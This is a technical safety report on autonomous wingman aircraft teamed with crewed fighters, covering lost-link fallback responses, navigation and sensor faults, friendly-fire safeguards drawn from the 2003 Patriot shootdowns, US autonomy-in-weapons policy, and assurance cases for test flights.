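If an MQ-9 Reaper flying alone loses its radio link for longer than a set time during take-off or landing, and is below a preset altitude, it climbs to that altitude on a preset heading. The climb takes it away from the ground and gives the link a chance to return. The aircraft then flies an emergency mission that the crew loaded beforehand. If a wingman just below and behind a fighter did the same, it could climb into the fighter.

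The fighter's pilot might not know that the climb had begun, because the wingman would normally report it over the link that has just failed. Even a pilot who sees the climb may not recognise it as a fault. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026), a CCA test pilot, writes that his instinct is to stop when a machine surprises him, but that unexpected behaviour from these aircraft "could be a good thing". A pilot who has learned to tolerate surprising tactics will probably be slower to recognise an emergency.

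The Department of Defense guide on uncrewed systems calls for these systems to enter a preconfigured safe state after a serious failure. It defines a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for the current mode and surroundings, so a response that is safe for a drone flying alone can be unsafe beside a crewed aircraft. An uncrewed wingman therefore needs separate fallback instructions for formation flight.

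### When the link drops

If both aircraft send messages at a fixed rate, each can detect a lost link when the other's messages stop. Hobbs and colleagues require a wingman to alert the lead's pilot and the operator when it doesn't know where the lead is, but that alert may need the same link. The lead's equipment should therefore raise an alarm when the wingman's messages stop. A link can also fail in only one direction. The lead may still receive the wingman's reports when the pilot's orders no longer reach the wingman, and the pilot's display will look normal unless each aircraft acknowledges the other's messages.

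Regaining a command link can be as dangerous as losing it. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, released in 2025, describes a Reaper that touched down normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023 and lost its command link three seconds later. The fallback software applied full power, and the aircraft lifted off again. The pilot's throttle lever was still at idle from the landing, so when the link returned six seconds after lift-off, the engine went to idle and the aircraft stalled. The pilot applied full power 11 seconds after the link returned but raised the nose too steeply, and the aircraft hit the runway. Nobody was hurt, but the $21.5 million aircraft was a total loss.

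The crew saw that the aircraft was going around but did not realise that the lost-link software was flying it, despite a loud beep, a red warning and a change in the camera picture. The investigating officer blamed the loss of the link and the crew, who should have moved the throttle to match or switched off the ground terminal. That is a fair finding about procedure, but the design relies heavily on the crew's memory, because a returning link restores an 18-second-old throttle setting.

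A wingman could repeat this mistake at a higher level. Suppose the pilot orders it to close the distance to 200 feet and the link drops. The wingman moves away, the link returns 20 seconds later, and the old order takes effect while the lead aircraft is turning. A safer rule is for the wingman to report what it is doing when the link returns and continue its fallback until the pilot sends a new order.

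The Kanoya crew had been having link problems every day. Maintainers replaced an antenna ten days before the crash, and the aircraft passed another check the day before. General Atomics later found a damaged antenna cable that was close to complete failure. Repeated dropouts are therefore a good reason to keep a wingman out of close formation, even if it passes its ground checks.

Friendly equipment can break a link too. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, says a Reaper lost its downlink during take-off in June 2021 because another crew powered on their aircraft near its ground terminal. The software continued the take-off without the pilot's correction for a drift to the left, and the aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire. A team with several aircraft and a ground station has many transmitters, so testers should check the links with all of them switched on.

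A lost link can also be a symptom of a larger failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Failure Doomed Predator* reports that a short circuit probably caused both the loss of contact and the crash of a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile in Afghanistan. A wingman should therefore check its own power and engine before it starts a long flight home, and the lead's pilot should not assume that a wingman that has lost its link is otherwise working properly. Sometimes the cause remains unknown. After an MQ-1 lost its link in 2017, the US Air Force could not determine why the crew failed to regain it or where the wreckage was.

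### Old and false position reports

A wingman that stops receiving reports can project the lead's last known path forward, but the lead may have changed its turn since. If the lead's acceleration can change by *a*, then after *τ* seconds the lead may be as far as

*aτ*²/2

from its projected position. For a change of 2 g, that is 32 feet after one second, 129 feet after two and 515 feet after four. A wingman 500 feet away can therefore lose its lead, for practical purposes, in under four seconds. A lone drone could wait much longer before doing anything.

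Reacting too quickly is also a problem, because a wingman that breaks away at every brief dropout would be useless and would alarm its pilot. The wingman could instead respond in stages, for example by no longer moving closer after half a second without a signal, starting to move away after one second, and giving up on rejoining after 30 seconds. Engineers would have to set these times from measurements of the real link.

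False reports need a different test, since messages keep arriving. If a report fails the reasonableness check, the wingman should treat it as missing. If the report conflicts with the wingman's own radar and neither is obviously wrong, the wingman should keep clear of both possible positions. The wingman should alert the lead's pilot when it rejects a report, because the pilot has no other way to know that their aircraft is sending bad data.

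### Jammed or false satellite navigation

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, and the receiver usually detects this at once. Spoofing replaces them with false ones and is harder to detect. The wingman can check for it by comparing the satellite position with the one from its inertial navigation system, which calculates position from the aircraft's measured accelerations and turns and needs no outside signal.

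Inertial systems typically drift by one nautical mile per hour, or about 1.7 feet per second. If two aircraft drift in opposite directions, the error in the distance between them grows by 3.4 feet per second, reaching 100 feet in half a minute and 500 feet in about two and a half minutes. The wingman therefore has more time than after a lost link and can widen its spacing gradually.

If a false signal shifts both aircraft's calculated positions equally, the calculated distance between them stays correct, although both may cross an airspace boundary. Formation flight becomes dangerous when only one aircraft is affected, or when one switches to inertial navigation and the other doesn't. The crew should know which navigation source each aircraft is using and avoid changing it on only one.

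The best remedy is to measure the lead's position directly. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Autonomy at USAF Exercise Using IR Sensing* (2026) describes a February flight in which an MQ-20 used infrared sensing with "Single Ship Ranging", where one aircraft estimates the range by itself. This could give a wingman an independent check, but estimating the range to a distant target is a different task from holding a safe distance at 500 feet.

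### Failed sensors and engines

Aircraft measure airspeed with a pitot head, a probe that senses the pressure of oncoming air. Janes reports that ice in this probe disrupted the flight controls of a British Army Watchkeeper drone, which stalled and crashed in February 2017. The official inquiry is the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019). The authority's former head criticised the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works".

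If a wingman has two airspeed sensors, it can detect when they disagree, and a third can show which one is probably wrong. But ice can block all three probes at once, so the wingman should also compare its airspeed with engine power and speed over the ground. If its airspeed reading is 20 knots too low and it speeds up to compensate, it closes on its lead at about 34 feet per second, or 500 feet in 15 seconds. A sensible fallback is to hold a fixed power and nose angle while moving away from the lead. The crew need to know that other wingmen that flew through the same cloud may have the same fault.

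Software can also be wrong about the aircraft's state. In 2014, another Watchkeeper's system registered a landing while the aircraft was still on final approach and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. Calculations can be wrong even when the sensor data is good. The autopilot error behind the YFQ-42A crash concerned the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics.

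Engine failures are easier to detect because the engine's speed and temperature change quickly. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) describes a Reaper that suddenly lost thrust in December 2024, slowed and gradually descended. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) reports that a crew flew another Reaper without power for nearly ten minutes before a forced landing.

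When a wingman loses thrust in formation, the immediate danger is that the aircraft behind will hit it. If the wingman slows at 0.1 g, an aircraft 500 feet directly behind will reach it in under 18 seconds. The wingman should turn out of the formation before descending, because another wingman may be underneath. Every crew must know beforehand which way the wingman will turn.

### Orders from an intruder

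Hobbs and colleagues connect a hostile takeover of an aircraft to all six of their hazards, but stolen data only to a failed mission. Protecting the wingman's commands from tampering therefore matters more for safety than keeping them secret, although a military team needs both.

The Department of Defense guide says an uncrewed system should carry out only valid commands from whoever is authorised to control it. The usual safeguard is authentication, in which each message carries cryptographic proof of its sender and a time or sequence number that stops anyone from reusing an old message. A wingman can ignore messages that fail this test and warn its pilot. If several messages in a row fail, or if orders pass the test but nobody in the team remembers giving them, the wingman should stop accepting new tasks and move away from crewed aircraft.

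Authentication doesn't help if an intruder has taken over a legitimate sender. The wingman's separation and weapons limits should therefore apply to every order, whoever sends it, and nobody should be able to change them over the link in flight. The crew also need an agreed way to confirm a suspicious order, preferably over a separate channel.

A compromised drone can also endanger the crewed aircraft in its team. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss warn in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* that a drone may be the least protected way into a larger network, which in a team includes a crewed fighter. The fighter should be able to receive a wingman's data without letting that data reach the fighter's flight controls.

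Security measures can cause a lost link. If two aircraft take off with mismatched encryption keys, the wingman will reject commands from its real pilot. Crews should test the keys before take-off, and the wingman should have a safe response in case the keys still fail.

### Choosing where the wingman goes

| Response | In formation | Near civil traffic | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | Predictable in straight flight, but a turning lead may cross its path | Controllers can predict it, until it leaves its cleared airspace | Makes it an easy target and may take it towards the enemy |
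| Climb or descend to a reserved altitude | Adds vertical distance, unless another aircraft is in between | Works well if controllers keep the altitude empty | An enemy who learns the altitude knows where to look |
| Leave formation | The best first move if the exit is clear | May take it into airspace that nobody has cleared | The lead loses nearby sensors and missiles |
| Return to base | Ends the danger to the lead, but the turn home may cross the formation | Nobody can redirect it around traffic on a long route | Defenders may mistake it for an enemy, or an enemy for it |
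| End the flight | Leaves a falling aircraft or debris beside the lead | Protects other aircraft only if there is a safe place to crash | Keeps the aircraft from flying on into enemy hands, but loses it |

No single response works everywhere, so a wingman needs a sequence of steps. It should first get clear of the lead aircraft, then move to a reserved altitude, wait for a set time and fly home. Planners have to check each step against the others, because a safe exit to the right doesn't help if the wingman must then cross an airliner's route to reach its reserved altitude.

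An enemy could exploit the second step of any such plan by jamming the link, which would send the wingmen away. But keeping a wingman close when it can't locate its lead puts the pilot at risk to preserve a cheaper aircraft. Under the Department of Defense guide, programmes should prioritise people's safety in mixed teams. A reasonable compromise is for the wingman to continue its task a mile or more away.

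In January 2024, an enemy drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports that defenders may have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base. The attack made it harder to justify having an autonomous wingman return to base by default when it loses contact. Such a return creates the same confusion, and defenders who have learned from Tower 22 may shoot the wingman down. Bases need to know its return route and time, and planners need alternative landing sites in case the base is under attack.

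A wingman should end its flight deliberately only as a last resort, for example by shutting down its engine or steering into an empty area, and it must be clear of the formation first. Never ending the flight can also be dangerous, because a lost wingman with half an hour of fuel at 400 knots could come down anywhere within about 200 nautical miles. In December 2014 a Reaper was running on backup batteries after its starter-generator failed, and it briefly lost its satellite return link. The crew tried to redirect it before it crashed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Failed Starter-Generator Caused Reaper Crash*. A wingman that has lost its link can't take new directions, so it needs crash sites loaded before take-off and an automatic trigger that won't destroy a healthy aircraft over a short dropout.

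### Six seconds in a turn

If a lead aircraft flies at 400 knots in a level right turn, banked at 60 degrees, its turn radius is about 8,200 feet and its turn rate is about 4.7 degrees per second. These figures come from formulas that Hobbs and colleagues use for formation flight. The radius in feet is *V*²/(11.26 tan *φ*) and the rate in degrees per second is 1091 tan *φ*/*V*, where *V* is the speed in knots and *φ* is the bank angle. The wingman, at the same altitude and 500 feet to the lead's right, is on the inside of the turn and flies at about 376 knots to stay alongside.

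The wingman loses its link at zero seconds and starts its fallback one second later. Under the first rule, it rolls level and holds its heading. Under the second, it turns away from the lead's last known position, which here means tightening its right turn to 3 g. The distances assume that the lead continues its turn and that the wingman changes its bank instantly.

| Time | What the wingman has to go on | What the lead's pilot knows | Distance, holding heading | Distance, turning away |
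|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A fresh report of the lead's turn | Nothing unusual | 500 ft | 500 ft |
| 1 s | No new report, so it declares the link lost | The display raises an alarm | 500 ft | 500 ft |
| 2 s | A projection of the lead's path | Hears the alarm | 470 ft | 520 ft |
| 3 s | The same projection, less reliable | Finds which wingman is silent | 400 ft | 580 ft |
| 4 s | An estimate that could be hundreds of feet out | Looks outside for it | 270 ft | 670 ft |
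| 5 s | As before | Sees its movement and begins to react | 130 ft | 810 ft |
| 6 s | As before | Is manoeuvring, if necessary | 220 ft, on the other side | 980 ft |

If the wingman holds its heading, the lead turns across its nose at about 5.3 seconds. The aircraft's reported positions are then 117 feet apart, which leaves under 70 feet between the lead's tail and the wingman's nose if both are the size of an F-16. The wingman reaches the crossing point less than a fifth of a second after the lead. If the wingman also sped up after levelling out, as it normally would to match the lead in straight flight, the two could collide. The pilot begins to react only just before the paths cross.

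The result is reversed for a wingman on the outside of the turn. It can safely roll level, because the lead turns away from it, but it can safely keep turning only while the lead does too. If the lead rolls level just as the link drops, a wingman that keeps turning crosses the lead's path about four seconds later. Hobbs and colleagues list "maintain current flight path" as a possible contingency. In a turn, an engineer could take that to mean either rolling level or continuing to turn, and each is dangerous on one side of the lead.

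Turning away works on either side of the lead, but it has limits. If the lead tightens its turn to 4 g when the wingman begins its response, a wingman on the inside of the turn that holds its heading has about three seconds before their paths cross. Turning away extends that to about six seconds, which may be enough for the pilot to avoid a collision. The rule also fails if two wingmen are on the same side, because the inner one would turn into the outer one. Jamming could make both respond at once, so planners would have to give each a separate exit, perhaps with the outer one turning and the inner one descending. Neither exit can use the direction reserved for the lead's escape.

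### Tests with broken or jammed links

In December 2020, an early teaming flight accidentally tested a lost connection. An XQ-58A drone was carrying equipment to connect an F-22 and an F-35, which couldn't otherwise share data over their stealthy links. Shephard Media's *USAF makes strides in stealthy connectivity, hypersonics and use of AI* reports that connectivity failed after take-off but the drone still flew semi-autonomously with the fighters. This is an encouraging sign that a drone can continue a planned flight, but it is weak evidence about formation safety without the distances between the aircraft or the manoeuvres they flew.

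In July, L3Harris (2026) announced a more recent test in which Shield AI's Hivemind flew a Green Wolf drone using threat data from L3Harris's electronic warfare software. The uncrewed aircraft detected and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention, and Unmanned Airspace's *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first DiSCO flight test* adds that Hivemind rerouted the drones that followed through a safe zone. Avoiding a jammed area is better than flying through one, but the announcement mentions no crewed aircraft. If a drone teamed with a crewed fighter changed route without explanation, it could create a hazard.

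Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, US Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger* reports that the 2026 test pairing an F-35 with an MQ-20 used "resilient communications". This phrase describes the design and doesn't show how a failed link would affect a nearby pilot.

Testers can safely study how an autonomous wingman responds to a lost link by flying a real wingman with a simulated lead aircraft and cutting the link without warning. They should cut it on both sides of a turn and during a join-up. They should also restore it at an awkward moment, because that is what destroyed the Reaper at Kanoya.

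## Preventing the autonomous aircraft from firing on its own side

A wingman that loses contact with its lead aircraft can usually make the team safer by moving away, but this doesn't protect the team from any missiles the wingman carries. The AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that both CCA designs have now launched, can hit a friendly aircraft many miles away. Safeguards therefore have to be built into the steps between finding a target and hitting it, each of which can endanger a friendly crew.

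| Step | What happens | How it could endanger a friendly crew |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors on the wingman or another aircraft pick up an object | Two aircraft close together look like one, or an old report puts one in the wrong place |
| Identification | Software and people sort the object into friend, enemy or unknown | A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder doesn't reply and looks like an enemy |
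| Choice of target | The wingman matches the pilot's order to one of the objects it is tracking | Two aircraft cross, and the software swaps their labels |
| Consent | A person approves the shot | The person sees the label "hostile" but not the evidence for it |
| Launch | The missile leaves the aircraft | The lead is in its path, or a fault releases it without an order |
| Missile flight | The missile follows data-link updates, then switches on its own radar | Its radar picks up a friendly aircraft near the target |

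Even if the decision to fire was correct, a friendly aircraft can move into danger before the missile arrives. Suppose a wingman fires at an aircraft 30 nautical miles away, and the missile and target close at 4,000 feet per second. The missile arrives after about 46 seconds. In that time a friendly fighter flying at 900 feet per second covers nearly seven nautical miles, enough to bring it from a safe distance to the target's side. The missile's radar can detect an aircraft but can't identify which side it belongs to. The wingman's software therefore has to check everywhere friendly aircraft could be when the missile arrives, which will rule out many shots in a crowded fight.

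### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) have no combat record to learn from. The best-documented case of an automated weapon killing friendly aircrew involves Patriot, a US Army air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly jets within eleven days, killing three airmen.

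In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, the second of a pair returning from Iraq. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew saw its symbol heading straight for them, queried the aircraft for an identification signal and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, which make it possible to distinguish the machine's contribution from that of the people involved.

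The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that an ordinary descent towards an airfield fitted them. The board of inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The computer worked as its programmers intended, as it did in the Learjet crash that Thomas uses to explain STPA.

Problems with both the Tornado and the battery contributed to the missing signal. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. Its crew had a procedure for flying without IFF but didn't know they needed it. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler query that all coalition aircraft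 used. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. It was less definite about Mode 1, and a power failure might have prevented the transponder from answering either query.

The Patriot crew fired at the mislabeled Tornado because of how they had been trained. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. This crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

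The crew also lacked information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at another battery. Air defenders call such a battery "autonomous", meaning that it is cut off, not run by software. A US Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) urged commanders to avoid such units and to run Patriot manually.

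*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the transponder failure led to the misidentification and that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes. The board's finding is more useful to anyone designing an autonomous wingman, because software will follow its rules every time.

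The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Lt. Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18C back to his carrier. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been largely cut off from other units, but here the involvement of a second battery and a command centre didn't prevent the mistake. Two radars of the same type running the same software can make the same mistake, which may have happened here. Central Command's summary doesn't explain why either battery misidentified the jet, so we can't divide the blame as precisely as in the Tornado's case.

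### Rare errors and thousands of friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both cases and judged Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. But its designers had made it largely automatic because they expected heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq it faced nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. If all 60 batteries could have detected every flight, there were about 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two shootdowns is a rate of less than one per million. A weapon can therefore meet a seemingly strict error limit for each encounter and still kill friendly crews in the first month of a war.

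The ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft also determines how much a missing IFF reply means. Suppose 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and enemies never reply. In a fight between 20 friendly aircraft and two enemies, an average of 0.4 friendly aircraft and two enemies would not reply, so a contact that doesn't reply has a one-in-six chance of being friendly. At Iraq's ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, at least 80 friendly flights would fail to reply for every missile. Patriot also used flight paths to identify targets, which would have cleared nearly all of these flights but did not clear the Tornado. A wingman's software should treat a contact that doesn't reply as "unknown" and require the pilot to look for other evidence.

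The board called Mode 4's performance in 2003 very poor and wrote that many exercises had already shown the problem. It was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. A CCA programme could repeat this mistake if it records missed IFF replies in exercises as a nuisance rather than a hazard.

### Crewed fighters shoot down friends too

The pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026 and survived. Two days later, Central Command said its preliminary assessment attributed the loss of the jet to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

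Much else about the incident is unsettled. Gordon (2026) reported in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that people familiar with the initial review said the other aircraft was an American fighter. Iran's armed forces said it was another F-16. Slayton (2026) writes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the crashed jet directly. Central Command didn't explain in its statement how the mistake happened, and the full investigation continues.

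In March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports blamed a crewed fighter. According to one described in TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, a single Kuwaiti Hornet fired three missiles, but TWZ could not independently confirm this.

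Pilots can fire on their own side even after looking at the target. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people.

These cases show that human pilots are an imperfect standard. Nobody publishes how often they correctly hold their fire, so it is impossible to calculate how good an autonomous wingman would have to be to match them. Software doesn't get frightened and can check every reported friendly position in a fraction of a second, but every wingman with the same software will make the same mistake in the same situation. If the reports from Kuwait are right, though, one frightened or confused human can also repeat an error three times before anyone stops him.

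### Safeguards before a launch

IFF is the first safeguard, and the Tornado inquiry shows how to make it more dependable. The jet's Mode 4 had passed a check by the ground crew before engine start. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry therefore wanted every aircraft to complete another IFF check, with a controller, after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every kind of IFF failure. A team could do a similar check at the join-up, with each wingman querying the lead and reporting the result to the pilot. A wingman that gets no reply should keep its weapons locked until somebody has found out why. But the check can't help when a friendly aircraft near the enemy switches off its transponder to stay hidden.

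No-fire zones, which a wingman must not fire into, still work when IFF fails. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, and planners can load these into the wingman as no-fire zones. The Tornado crew followed the published heights and speeds for returning aircraft, but whoever wrote them had not accounted for the Patriot batteries' positions. A corridor only protects a crew if the weapon's software contains it. The wingman should reject a shot if the target or any part of the missile's path is in a zone. However, an enemy who learns where a corridor is can also fly down it.

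A wingman flying close to the lead also needs a clear line of fire. If no friendly aircraft may be within 10 degrees of the missile's initial path, a lead 500 feet to one side is outside the limit when it is 2,000 feet ahead, but inside it at 3,000 feet. Because a guided missile turns towards its target soon after launch, the software has to check the curved path. Otherwise, a wingman on the lead's left that fires at a target to the right could send the missile across the lead's nose.

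A fighter pilot has a master arm switch, which keeps the weapons from firing until the pilot turns it on. An autonomous wingman has nobody aboard to do this, but its designers can put a break in the firing circuit that the mission autonomy software cannot close. The pilot of the crewed aircraft would close it with a separate command, handled by separate electronics. The circuit should stay open during take-off, transit and the join-up, and open again if the link to that pilot drops. This guards well against a software fault that releases a missile by accident, but not against a deliberate shot at the wrong aircraft.

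The self-defence rules for an uncrewed wingman should be stricter than Patriot's. The Patriot crew fired quickly because they thought they were about to die. A wingman can wait for better evidence, because if it waits too long, the air force loses an aircraft but no crew. There is a good case for never letting it fire on weaker evidence just to save itself. When the lead aircraft is under attack, the pilot's life is at stake, so the pilot may reasonably accept more doubt about whether the target is hostile.

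### What a pilot can check before consenting

Suppose a wingman detects an approaching aircraft at 40 nautical miles and the pilot wants to fire by 30. If the two sides close at 2,000 feet per second, the pilot has about 30 seconds to do everything, including flying the fighter. In that time, a pilot with a good display could check:

- whether the contact has failed to reply to IFF, or nobody has queried it yet
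- whether a friendly aircraft is reporting a position near it
- whether it is in a return corridor
- whether the fighter's own radar shows the same object in the same place
- whether a controller who can see more of the battle agrees.

Five checks at six seconds each use up the whole half-minute, so software should do the first three and show the results. The last two deserve more of the pilot's time because they can add information the wingman doesn't have. The pilot cannot examine how a neural network arrived at a label. Wood and colleagues note the common objection that decision-support software worsens automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends. A pilot is more likely to question a display that reads "no IFF reply, not on any flight plan" than one that reads "hostile".

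The pilot's consent to fire also goes out of date as aircraft move. If the wingman fires 10 seconds after the pilot agrees, every aircraft in the area may be a mile and a half from where the pilot saw it. A safer design would tie consent to one tracked object and cancel it after a few seconds, or immediately if that object's track merges with another or the link drops. The pilot would sometimes have to consent twice and might lose a good shot, but that is acceptable when friendly aircraft are nearby.

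Human consent is a safeguard only when the person has enough time, independent information and permission to refuse. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, had information from only one computer, and had been trained to trust it.

### What the missile tests tested

The YFQ-42A fired its AIM-120 over the China Lake range in California in November 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). It fired at a digital target in secluded airspace (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Earlier flights with inert missiles had tested the aircraft's handling, its data link to the weapon, and whether it carried out operator commands precisely.

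An internal bay adds steps that can fail, because the doors have to open and the missile has to drop clear before it flies off. It could also add some protection, since the missile can't leave while the doors are closed. The YFQ-44A carries its missiles under its wings, so it has no such barrier.

The Air Force allows only a human operator to decide to release a CCA's weapon. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, doesn't identify who authorised the shot or say whether that person was in a cockpit or on the ground. The operator's location matters because a ground operator in a test has no aircraft to fly and can give the decision full attention.

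| Aircraft | Date | Missile | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey) | November 2025 | Radar-guided missile | Airborne target, shot down |
| MQ-28 (Australia) | 8 December 2025 | AIM-120, carried externally | Jet-powered target drone, destroyed |
| YFQ-44A (US) | Announced July 2026 | Inert AIM-120, carried externally | Digital |
| YFQ-42A (US) | November 2026 | AIM-120, from an internal bay | Digital |

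The Australian shot tested more of the sequence than the YFQ-44A shot did. *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* (Defense-Aerospace, 2025) describes a trial with crewed and uncrewed aircraft in which the missile had to find and hit a real target. The YFQ-44A's missile was inert, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Air Force Times, 2026), and its target was digital, so a missile's radar could not have detected it. This was a sensible way to start because the first thing to establish is whether the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly.

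These launches are very weak evidence about friendly fire because the testers knew in advance that the target was an enemy and kept other aircraft away. A useful test would put several friendly aircraft in the wingman's view, switch off one transponder, swap two tracks and send one of the aircraft home by an unexpected route. The wingman would carry no live missile, and it would pass if it did not ask to fire. Testers should also give the pilot some wrong recommendations without warning and count how many the pilot approves.

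### Directive 3000.09 and allied rules

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use, including guided missiles that can select targets automatically. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

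Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and must undergo realistic testing before fielding. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the people who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless a listed exemption applies.

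The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The Air Force's promise that CCAs will not fire without a human decision therefore goes further than the directive, and the Air Force could withdraw it. While the promise holds, a CCA counts as semi-autonomous and should not need the senior review. A software update alone would change that if it let the aircraft choose its own targets. Letting a pilot select targets as a group is another weak point. If a pilot selects "the four aircraft to the north" and a friendly fighter chases them, the CCA may count the fighter as part of the group.

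The text may already be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it.

Allies have different legal positions on autonomous weapons. International forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Britain, France and Australia are parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires members to review whether each new weapon is lawful. The United States has not ratified it but carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones, while Britain calls for human involvement suited to the context.

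None of these positions covers formations with aircraft from more than one country. If an Australian wingman flies with an American fighter, the two air forces have to agree beforehand whose pilot may approve a shot, whose rules of engagement apply, and whose list of friendly aircraft the wingman carries. They also have to load the same IFF codes, which nobody had loaded for the battery that shot down the Tornado.

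## Deciding that the team may fly, and keeping that decision valid

Before a team's first joint flight, its engineers have hazard tables, separation calculations, filter tests, simulator results and lost-link trials. Someone has to judge whether these show that the flight would be safe. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It splits one large claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each, so that others can look for weak points.

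### An assurance case for one claim

An exercise might consist of 20 daylight flights with one lead fighter and one uncrewed wingman, which stays 500 feet away and never closes faster than 100 feet per second. Because nobody can guarantee that a collision is impossible, the engineers would define the claim "the wingman will not collide with the lead" as a chance of collision below one in a million per flight.

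| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wingman has room to stop closing | Separation formula, with measured delays and braking | The lead never turns towards the wingman at more than 1 g | The lead's pilot breaks hard to avoid a third aircraft |
| The wingman knows where the lead is | Flights that compare position reports with the range's own tracking | Its second sensor doesn't share the first one's errors | Both sources drift together |
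| The safety filter stops a dangerous approach | Flights against a simulated lead | The autopilot carries out the filter's commands | The autopilot has a fault of its own |
| The wingman leaves safely if the link or filter fails | Link cut without warning on both sides of a turn | Its exit is empty | Another aircraft has moved into the exit |
| Only one person commands the wingman | Rehearsed handovers | The pilot and ground operator both see who has command | One display is out of date |
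| The aircraft in the exercise is the one that the engineers tested | Record of software versions and parts | Nobody has changed anything since | A technician loads an update the night before |

If the lead turns toward the wingman at 1 g throughout, and the wingman brakes at 2 g after a half-second delay, the gap shrinks by about 263 feet before the wingman stops closing. Position error takes up another 30 feet and the length of two F-16-sized aircraft about 50, so a 500-foot spacing leaves nearly 160 feet to spare. No spacing is enough if the lead turns in at 2 g, so the first sub-claim depends on the pilot's agreement to turn away from the wingman. A mock attack is the kind of event that would make a pilot forget that agreement.

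Writing down the assumptions also shows where borrowed evidence doesn't fit. TWZ reports that the X-62A and a crewed F-16 exchanged data directly throughout their dogfights, so those flights are no evidence for the second sub-claim when the lead's reports have stopped.

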